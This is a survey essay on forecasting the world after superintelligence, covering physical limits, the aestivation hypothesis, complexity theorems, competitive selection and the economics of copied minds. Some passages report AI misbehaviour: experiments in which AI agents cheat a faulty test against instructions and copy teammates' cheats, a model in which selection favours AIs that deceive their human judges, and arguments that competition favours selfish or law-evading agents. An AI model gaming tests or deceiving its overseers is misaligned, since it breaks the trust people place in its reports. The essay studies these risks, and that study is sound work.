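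Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises predictions of Dyson spheres within a few years of superintelligence on similar grounds. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI gives no estimate for a Dyson sphere, but recommends defining a technology concretely, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. The only public example it knew of was Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in weeks. At one doubling a month, 44 doublings would take less than four years if there were no other constraints.

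This method avoids having to model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The method doesn't rule out technologies the experts couldn't develop, because smarter AIs might succeed where they would fail. The approach has had some successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point, and that the approach's failures might look much worse.

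Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years is for construction once the automated mines and factories exist. Nobody has carefully estimated how long a superintelligence would take to develop them.

Whether a superintelligence would want to expand is a separate question from whether it could. Most goals give an agent some reason to gather resources, but Gallow and Tarsney showed that this falls far short of predicting what it will do. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now at half the speed of light if they had set out two billion years ago. We see no sign of any. If such civilisations were common, this would be strong evidence that they seldom start colonisation waves, but if we are the first within reach, we can infer nothing from it about what our successors will do. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's prediction of expansion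 should therefore also expect advanced civilisations to be rare.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Forecasts from known physics can still fail. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that we see no aliens because they are aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. Erasing a bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, so the same amount of energy can erase more bits when the surroundings are colder. The cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, is now at about 3 kelvin. As space expands, it will cool to a floor of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could apparently do about 10^30 times as much computing with it. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilisation trying to maximise its computing would gather resources and then wait.

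They listed six assumptions behind the hypothesis, including that these civilisations can expand, coordinate and defend their territory. The mistake was not in any of the six. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found it in the thermodynamics. (This is the same Bennett who had worked on reversible computing.)

When a computer erases a bit, entropy, or disorder, has to increase somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues had implicitly assumed that a civilisation must put this entropy into the background radiation. But it can use anything that is not yet as disordered as it could be. Suppose it has a hot object and a cold one. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasing, while the cold object absorbs the entropy. This works until both objects are at the same temperature. The number of bits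 the civilisation can erase in this way is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the entropy of its resources now and S_max is the most they could have with the same energy. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

Waiting would benefit the civilisation only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. It could then draw only on the difference between its own warmth and the colder sky, which would allow more erasures as the sky cooled. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether even this incentive to wait would remain in a more realistic model. Before the civilisation reaches that stage, a cooling sky is an extra reason to seize matter early, since even inert material can be used as insulation to trap some of the radiation. In his blog post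 *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson added that computers waste less when they run slowly, but that a civilisation should still start them as soon as possible.

Correcting the physics thus changed the forecast from sleeping civilisations to busy ones. Sandberg and colleagues had overlooked an option when they inferred what a civilisation would do from Landauer's principle, which was never in dispute. They had even noted that bits could be erased using something other than energy, but thought that making a supply of it would take work unless nature provided one. Nature provides a great deal, since the universe is full of hot stars surrounded by cold space.

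### Proved limits and assumed ones

Physical limits depend on evidence, and some are less secure than others. Ord warns that his figure for the size of the reachable universe assumes the standard model of cosmology, which he doesn't regard as settled. If the expansion of space stops accelerating, the reachable universe may have no boundary. A mathematical theorem is more secure, because no later discovery can overturn it if the proof is correct and the theorem's terms apply.

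Nielsen suggested in 1998 that theorems could show what even an AI that dominated the Earth would be unable to do. He thought that researchers could find many more such theorems without new physics. In 1982, for example, two groups used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

Nielsen also drew on complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. His example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in every case. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, but the standard proof covers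 only machines that use neither randomness nor quantum effects.

Combined with Lloyd's bound, a theorem of this kind could give a very strong forecast. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms of matter, most of it dark matter. Even if all of it computed at Lloyd's limit, a problem that takes 2^500 steps would take more than 10^39 years.

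But the theorem would have to cover every possible method. Finding a 500-bit password by trying each possibility takes up to 2^500 trials. Grover's algorithm, a quantum computing method, needs only about 2^250. If each kilogram searched its own share of the passwords, the same matter could in principle finish within a day, even at a million operations per trial. A forecaster who knew only the first method would have been wrong by more than forty orders of magnitude.

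In November 2026, AI proved a limit of the kind Nielsen wanted, concerning the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To calculate the permanent, you choose one number from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half the terms, so here it is ad − bc. A shortcut calculates the determinant of an n-by-n grid in roughly n³ steps, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent.

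The theorem, VP ≠ VNP, means that no such shortcut exists. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The question had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with computer-checkable versions. We can now predict that no superintelligence will find an efficient way to calculate every permanent exactly by arithmetic. A superintelligence may still find good approximations, or fast methods for particular grids.

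Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It didn't name the algorithms, and said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards meant to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency found the discovery new and valid. Anyone who treated the full strength of these systems as a limit on AI was relying on an assumption that has now failed.

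A one-time pad is a form of encryption that provably cannot be broken by any amount of computing. The sender combines the message with a random key that is just as long and never reused, so every message of that length is equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees. But a superintelligence could steal the key or persuade the recipient to reveal the message. The proof rules out only breaking the encryption by computation, so a forecaster who predicts that the message will stay secret also has to rule out every other way of learning it.

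### What limits leave open

An obvious objection is that knowing the limits helps us rule things out but tells us very little about what will happen. Nielsen himself called the constraints he had discussed "arguably not so interesting". Sandberg agrees that physics leaves a great deal open. He can predict that nobody from Earth will reach Andromeda within a million years, but whether anyone sets out, and whether they go as pilgrims, artists or competitors, depends on their culture.

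He also argues that wealth increases the range of choices. Nomads can't carry a temple or a library. Bronze Age civilisations tended to build pyramids, which are fairly simple to make, while richer societies could build in many more styles. If this pattern continues, a civilisation with the energy of a star will be harder to predict from physics than a band of hunter-gatherers, at least until it approaches its own limits.

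The logarithmic score supports part of the objection. A forecaster who already gives perpetual motion machines a probability of zero gains no bits by hearing that they are impossible. Many physical limits exclude only worlds that no informed person expected, but some exclude worlds that people do expect, such as one in which energy use keeps growing by 3% a year for thousands of years. If a civilisation lasts for a million years after superintelligence arrives, its energy use can grow that fast for only a tiny fraction of that time.

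Limits also help us predict what agents will do when they are pushing hard against those limits. Racing cyclists nearly all crouch over the handlebars because air resistance slows anyone who doesn't, while people out for a gentle ride sit however they like. Rivals racing for resources in space would likewise have much less choice about how to act than a singleton with more energy than it wants, which could go a very long time without being constrained in this way.

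## Competitive selection

If the world after superintelligence contains many competing powers, a forecaster may be able to predict some of their traits without following their reasoning, just as you can predict that the leaders of a bicycle race will be crouching without knowing anything about the cyclists. Where agents vary, pass on their traits and grow at different rates, the traits that aid growth come to dominate, however clever the agents are.

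Five conditions have to hold:

- Variation: agents differ in some trait, such as how much of their income they reinvest.
- Inheritance: an agent's successors tend to share the trait. They may be copies, offspring, imitators or the same agent later on.
- Differences in growth: agents with the trait multiply, or gather resources, faster than agents without it.
- Time: the difference lasts long enough for the faster growers to take over.
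- No power is able and willing to stop the process.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection, which concern variation, inheritance and growth, in 1970. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that none of them depends on biology.

The arithmetic is simple. If two lineages grow exponentially and s is the difference between their growth rates, then after t years

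ratio of their sizes = starting ratio × e^(st).

A type that starts as one in a thousand has an initial ratio of 1 to 999. It reaches half of the population when e^(st) = 999, so st is about 6.9.

| Annual advantage | Years from one in a thousand to half | Years from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 1 point | 690 | 1,380 |
| 10 points | 69 | 138 |

A type that starts a thousand times rarer takes only twice as long, so even a very rare trait can become dominant. The time also depends on how fast the agents reproduce. Hendrycks thinks that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. If the advantage were one percentage point per day instead of per year, the 690 years would become 690 days.

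If a trait's advantage changes, its spread depends on the sum of that advantage over time. A trait that helps by one point for 300 years and then hurts by one point for 300 years ends up as common as it began. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that selection seems weak today partly because technology changes too quickly for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to take over. If technology eventually stops improving, selection will have time to finish. The argument from selection may therefore be a better guide to the distant future than to the first decades after superintelligence, which is unusual for a forecast.

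Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their populations grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Probably few people would have chosen this outcome, but nobody was in a position to choose. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition again leads to an outcome that almost no one would have chosen.

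Inheritance is the condition that superintelligence puts most in doubt. An equation by the population geneticist George Price shows why:

change in the average of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

Here z measures the trait in each agent, f is the agent's number of successors, f̄ is the average of f, and z′ is the average trait among the agent's successors. The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The last term is the change in the trait between agents and their successors, weighted by each agent's number of successors. It is zero if successors are exact copies.

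AI systems that design their successors might make them very unlike themselves, and those differences could outweigh the effect of selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the example of a single line of programs, each designing the next, in which every program could be less successful than the one before. Harris proves that success rises to the highest level the lineages can reach if success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants like itself. The second assumption is plausible for software, which is easy to copy.

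### Colonists at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) uses selection to forecast the behaviour of colonists spreading between the stars, about whom we know almost nothing. He assumes that their values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that an empty star system belongs to whoever gets there first, and that technology has stopped improving. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front of the wave will eventually be those whose way of life moves them outwards fastest, because everyone else will have fallen behind.

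In the model, a colony gathers resources at its star and then launches "seeds" to found new colonies. The number of seeds that survive the journey is

G = R/(CA),

where R is what the colony has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is how many it must launch for one to survive. Suppose that colonies at the front average two surviving seeds each. Some of them could launch a little earlier, or send their seeds a little further, and lose more seeds but pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1, so that each colony at the front replaces itself with just one other, however many seeds it launches.

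Since nearly all the seeds die, colonies will spend a lot of resources on making them tougher. If the danger is constant along the route, a seed that is twice as tough is lost at half the rate, and the number needed for one survivor falls to its square root. A colony that would have launched a trillion ordinary seeds could do as well with a million of the tougher ones, using the same total resources if each took a million times as much to build.

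Hanson also derives some of the colonists' preferences. They are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep up with the colonization wave. Those who fall behind stay longer at each star, and colonists left at a star after the main launch are in a hurry to leave. Few remain far behind the front, where much matter lies unused. If the first colonists already had these preferences, they would not leave home until economic growth there had begun to slow.

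These forecasts are very detailed, and they are all conditional. Hanson wrote that his assumptions were not the only reasonable ones. Ten years later, Hanson (2008) gave the main condition more prominence in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where he says that our descendants' personalities depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict so much from selection because living things hardly coordinate beyond the level of the tribe.

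### What competition might eliminate

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether the things we value would survive such a process on Earth. In one of his scenarios, emulations buy more and more of their mental work from specialists. It is cheaper to hire an arithmetic module than to be good at arithmetic, and eventually it is cheaper to hire a module that makes your decisions. Emulations that keep doing all their own mental work lose ground to those that don't. The result could be a society richer and more intricate than ours in which nobody is conscious. In his other scenario, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because those who take time for music or friendship earn less.

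Bostrom argues that we could lose the pleasures evolution gave us, because they suited the conditions of our past. He argues that people today are far from doing what would spread their genes most. For example, most men do not try to donate to sperm banks. Some pleasures might survive as forms of display, since jokes and dancing advertise qualities that are otherwise hard to see. However, advanced minds might be able to hire auditors to inspect those qualities directly, which could use far fewer resources than dancing.

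Bostrom distinguishes between losing your resources to a competitor and keeping them while your share of the total shrinks. Suppose people who value leisure start with 99.9% of the world's wealth and their wealth grows at 2% a year, while agents that reinvest everything start with the other 0.1% and theirs grows at 3%. After 690 years the two groups are equally wealthy, but the leisured group is about a million times richer than it was at the start. A forecast that a way of life will shrink to a tiny share of the total therefore doesn't rule out that it will flourish.

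Bostrom still considers this outcome a disaster, because the missing share could have supported more lives worth living. He also doubts that the minority could protect its property forever. Protection would become more important once total wealth stopped growing, because a group could then gain only at another's expense.

He does not claim that either scenario will happen. He thinks we have no strong reason for or against assuming that competition leads there.

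### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks applies the argument to AI agents that companies and armed forces use against their rivals. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid being caught. The less scrupulous agent will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they will act in ways that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

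But having more options is not always an advantage in a market. Customers may prefer an agent that cannot break the law, just as dog owners prefer a dog that doesn't bite. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered Hendrycks in a paper with Simon Friederich, and returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The paper compares AI development with domestication, in which breeders can choose docile animals to reproduce. Even a highly competitive market might select for obedience in this way. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for superintelligent AIs that reproduce on their own, outside human control. So the disagreement is largely about who will control the selection, and after superintelligence that may not be humans.

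Breeders can also get traits they did not ask for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, bred populations of twenty AI agents that all used the same language model but had different instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions. In a third set of populations, which had no market, they replaced two agents at random each round. Nobody told the agents the payment rules or how they were doing.

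| Averages over ten runs | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. Selection favored brevity, and accuracy collapsed because the model calculates less reliably when it writes less. The market did not reward wrong answers, so a forecaster who knew only the prices could have predicted the short answers but not the errors. This market was very small and simple, but the same difficulty should arise wherever traits are connected in ways that nobody has worked out.

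Harris models a more worrying case, in which people decide which AIs get to reproduce and an AI can impress them either by being capable or by deceiving them. Selection then favours both capability and deception. Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tests instead of human judgement.

Traits can also spread without selection. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using six leading models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Among agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, 4% when they saw only honest work, and 94% when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.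 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was assigned to cheat in every round and 64 were assigned to be honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

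This is good evidence of transmission, at least for programming problems with a faulty test. But no agent gained successors by cheating, and no honest agent disappeared, so the covariance in Price's equation is zero and the whole rise comes from agents changing their behaviour. Selection would begin if, for example, a company shut down the agents whose code failed and copied those whose code passed.

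Even the transmission was limited. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but a fresh agent working from their notes was only slightly more likely to (39% against 32%). Selection would have little effect on a habit that disappears so easily. One could instead treat the cheat itself as what reproduces, as biologists sometimes do with ideas. Agents did copy accepted cheats more than rejected ones. That might help us predict which ideas will spread, but not which agents will control the future.

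*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines selection among firms, states and cultures. It argues that all three serve human interests partly because they need people. For example, workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep people closely involved will lose to firms that don't. A state that lives off taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Ideologies have until now depended on living human believers, which limited how much they could harm those believers and still survive. That limit disappears if AIs can keep an ideology going.

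This could happen without a sudden jump in ability, and even if no AI sought power and every system did what its owner wanted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. That objection is fair for a forecast of the next few decades, but it is weaker if we assume that superintelligence arrives. A more important question then is whether people can use their remaining power to change the rules, since Kulveit and colleagues expect economic, political and cultural losses to reinforce one another.

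### Copying the winning strategy

An agent that cares about the distant future can anticipate selection and adapt to it. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can spread about as fast as a rival that only wants to spread, if it waits to create those lives until there is nowhere left to go. Its probes would need to carry a few extra instructions, which would add almost nothing to their weight. If this made them slower by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the part we can reach is finite. Error-correcting codes could protect the instructions from mutation along the way.

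The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated the idea in a general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Under this assumption, whatever strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much influence, then decide later what to do with it. The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

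If everyone copies the fastest growers, s is zero and everyone's share stays the same. A forecaster could still use selection to predict how agents behave while they are competing, but not their ultimate values. To predict those, the forecaster would have to know who held what at the start.

In practice, not everyone can copy the winner. Some values rule out the winning strategy. For example, people who think it wrong to create miserable workers can't do so for a thousand years and then stop. Other people care mainly about the present. Christiano thinks they would lose influence once, at the beginning, without changing how the competition works afterwards. In the discussion of his post, Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss of influence could mean losing much of the future's potential value. He added that people make mistakes and can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.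 An AI adviser could help, but one that defers to its users may also defer to their mistakes. Christiano shares some of this worry, especially that people will hand resources to an AI whose goals differ from theirs because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

Space colonisation may also give selection fewer chances to act than Hanson assumed. His colonists hop between nearby stars, with a new generation at each stop. *Space races* notes that long-range colonisation involves few generations, which leaves less opportunity for selection. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, launchers around the Sun send probes directly to other galaxies. A type with a 10% advantage per generation takes about 72 generations to grow from one in a thousand to half the population, and after two generations it would still be close to one in a thousand.

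### Ending the competition

The remaining condition is that nobody stops the process. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could do so reliably. A single country could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise whole, conscious minds, but this would make it less productive than its rivals. Selection would then continue among countries. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could favour activities it valued for their own sake, and it would not have to control everything else.

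Bostrom counts stable alliances as singletons, along with world governments and single machines. He suggests that advanced minds might commit themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect and alter their motives. If so, even a war between many powers might end with a coalition in which some members had kept their taste for art and friendship. Nobody could then expel them, but forming the coalition would involve losses and danger.

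Assadi allows for more ways to avoid competitive selection. A world government could ban practices that help in competition, or several powers could agree to restrain themselves. If defence became much easier than attack, a community could even ignore its neighbours' growth. Suppose an evolutionary future follows whenever all three are missing. Then its probability is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that powers fail to coordinate given no world government, and that defence is too weak given both failures. If each is 50%, the product is 12.5%.

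Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility requires very confident beliefs. But if you gave each safeguard a 78% chance of existing, even after the others had failed, the chance of all of them failing would be only about 1%. The safeguards may well fail together, though. A world too divided to form a government would probably also struggle to keep a treaty, so 78% is a lot to expect in that case.

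### Knowing the process but not the winner

Even if selection certainly operates, we may not know what it favours. In Hanson's model the greedy end up at the front of colonisation, but his paper quotes some astronomers who used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing terrible weapons, so the ones that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are the least inclined to conquer it. A year later Michael Papagiannis predicted that the galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations", because those that failed to give up material growth would not survive its limits.

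Bostrom's first scenario is similarly uncertain. Mental modules might have to fit one another so closely that the most efficient combination would be something like a whole human mind. He sees no compelling reason to expect this, but he can't rule it out. Hanson could say so much about the frontier because success there has a simple measure, the speed at which colonists advance. In an economy, success depends on what other agents want to buy and what the authorities choose to tax, and both would change as the agents changed.

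## The economics of copying minds

It may be easier to forecast what minds will earn after superintelligence than which kinds will outcompete the others. Training a human lawyer takes more than twenty years, counting childhood, and the next lawyer takes just as long. Once a trained mind exists as software, anyone who has the file can make another for the cost of hardware and power. If nothing restricts copying, people will keep making copies until a new one would earn only what it costs to run. By then every copy in that line of work earns about that amount, and so does any human who competes with them.

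Suppose that skilled work earns $100 an hour, that a copy costs $2 an hour to run, and that pay falls with the square root of the number of workers. If the workforce grows N-fold,

pay = $100/√N.

Pay reaches $2 when √N is 50, so the workforce grows 2,500-fold, or a little over eleven doublings. The final pay of $2 doesn't depend on the square root, but the size of the workforce does.

| Fall in pay when the workforce doubles | Growth in workforce before pay reaches $2 | Growth in total pay |
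|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50-fold | none |
| 29% (the square root) | 2,500-fold | 50-fold |
| 21% | 125,000-fold | 2,500-fold |
| 16% | 6.25 million-fold | 125,000-fold |

A forecaster who knows what a copy costs can therefore predict pay quite well while having almost no idea how many copies there will be.

The land, buildings and machines that the copies work with also have owners. If the square-root formula holds from the first worker onwards and these other inputs stay fixed, half of all output goes to the workers and half to the owners. Output per original worker rises from $200 an hour to $10,000. The income of a person who lives on wages falls from $100 an hour to $2, while the income from an average share of the other inputs rises from $100 an hour to $5,000.

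### Hanson's emulations

Hanson described the future as a fog in 1994, as he later did in his reply to Vinge, but he thought copied minds were an exception that could be foreseen well in advance. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers a contract lawyer who has become an emulation, which Hanson called an upload. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, but she will agree to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person.

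This forecast requires very little knowledge of psychology. Pay would fall even if most emulated lawyers refused to make copies or held out for a comfortable life. Only a small minority would have to accept copying and lower pay, as long as its members were too numerous to conspire to keep pay high. Forecasting human birth rates, by contrast, requires knowing what ordinary couples want.

Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until people can only just support themselves. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls this model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but thinks it would work for minds that people can copy like software. Hanson attributes the failure to the world changing too fast for natural selection to spread the values that lead to the largest families. He added that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon outpace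 the fastest rate at which humans can have babies. Copying would remove that limit, because the number of copies could grow as fast as factories made hardware.

Hanson did not present any of this as an ideal. In a published debate with James Hughes, he complained that Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* had portrayed him as a gleeful advocate of a pampered ruling class. He did argue that total wealth would rise, so taxing the copies could leave almost everyone better off than banning them would.

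In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends the scenario to a whole society. He assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields while keeping the answers consistent. Where he doesn't know a quantity, he picks the most likely value or one that keeps the analysis simple. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, where supply and demand give the clearest predictions.

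Hanson estimates that a typical emulation will run about a thousand times faster than a human. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which would feel to such a mind like a tenth of a second, roughly a human reaction time. So emulations that want to talk in virtual reality without a noticeable delay must run on hardware within about 15 kilometres of one another. This is one reason to expect them to crowd into dense cities, as he predicts.

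He also predicts that by the time a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available, pay in almost every job will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He expects most of that pay to go to copies of the thousand most productive people. These copies will work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, and most will be temporary, ending after a short task. The economy will double every few weeks, which is roughly how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods.

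Hanson thought standard economics would still apply, for several reasons. Emulations would have human minds, so what social scientists know about people would carry over. Pay close to the cost of survival would not be new, since most humans before industry and nearly all animals lived near subsistence. He also thought past forecasters had foreseen, at least dimly, the social effects of disruptive technologies.

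He told Gizmodo that pay for each type of job would fall to the sum of three things: the cost of running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. The second term becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. If training costs $500,000 and each copy works for 10,000 hours, training adds $50 an hour if there is one copy, but only two cents an hour per copy if there are 2,500. The third term could be much larger, because someone who owns the only mind with a certain skill has no competitor forcing the price down to the cost of hardware and training.

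Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that Hanson keeps inferring what emulations will do from what humans typically do, even though employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. They might pick humble workaholics who are content to serve and have hardly any personal life, in which case Caplan thought most of Hanson's detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. Hanson does allow for selection, since he expects emulations to be elite and to work very long hours. Caplan's point is still a good reason to distrust the forecasts about marriage, religion and leisure, but it doesn't weaken the forecast that pay will fall, because a fall would be even more likely if the copies didn't ask to be paid.

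The book also assumes that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI are even halfway to human ability. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, already listed a related assumption, that human-level intelligence is too complex to understand, among the most uncertain. Hanson's assumption about which would come first now looks wrong, since nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI trained on text is solving famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who relied on the book's account of emulated society would have prepared for the wrong kind of mind. But its argument about pay still applies to any software that can do a job.

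### Copies that work for the group

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for ant colonies.

A superorganism's advantage comes largely from being able to delete copies of its members. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save one member's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best, and delete the rest. Both methods need copies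 that accept deletion, because an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

When pay is close to running costs, a small advantage can be decisive. If ordinary copies produce $2 of work an hour and a superorganism's copies produce $2.20 on the same hardware, the superorganism can bid the hardware rent up to, say, $2.10 an hour. The ordinary copies then earn too little to pay for the hardware they need to exist. If they earned $100 an hour, a rent of $2.10 would hardly affect them.

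Some people might accept deletion on these terms. Hanson compared it to forgetting a party because you were too drunk. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. He admits that this isn't quite the same question, because an emulation facing deletion has to identify with a sibling copy that already exists. But as with Hanson's lawyer, a few willing people would be enough.

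Shulman's superorganisms also weaken the forecast about pay. Members of a group with stable, shared values could agree to limit their numbers and keep the profits from a skill nobody else had. In the example above, a group that controlled every copy would make the most money at 625 times the original workforce, where pay is $4 an hour, only twice the competitive figure and within Hanson's factor of four. But if pay halved whenever the workforce doubled, extra copies would bring in no more money, so the group would have no reason to make them.

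Copying might also help end competition. If two hostile states wanted a treaty limiting dangerous technology, each could contribute copies of a mind it trusts to a joint inspection team. They could regularly reset the team to its saved state to keep its loyalties from drifting. Because the inspectors would forget what they had seen, neither state would need to fear spying. Shulman concludes that emulations could make a singleton easier to form, and a singleton could set pay at whatever level it chose.

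The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, whom Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, expects cheap copying to make life more diverse and less valuable, much as cheap machines lowered the value of physical labour. Hanson agreed that people value cheap life less.

Hutter's forecast of what others would pay to save a copy is convincing. If a copy was backed up this morning, its destruction costs its employer a few hours' work, or a few dollars at $2 an hour. The saved original becomes much more valuable, because losing it would mean paying for all the training again. But the cost of replacing a copy doesn't determine how much its life matters to it. A copy that wants to go on existing may take little comfort in a twin that will carry on its work. The attitudes Hutter forecasts could therefore be mistaken.

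### An economy run by AI

By 2024 Shulman was applying the same arguments to AI in general. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he considers AI that can do the work of top human professionals on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. An AI that worked all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour would do $876,000 worth of work. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $30,000 at the time. Shulman thought its computing power was close to a brain's, though it had less memory. At $100 an hour, an AI running on one H100 could earn the price of another in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

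The price of the same chip, spread over four years of continuous use, comes to 86 cents an hour. So $2 an hour, including power, is a reasonable estimate of the running cost if one chip can do a skilled person's work.

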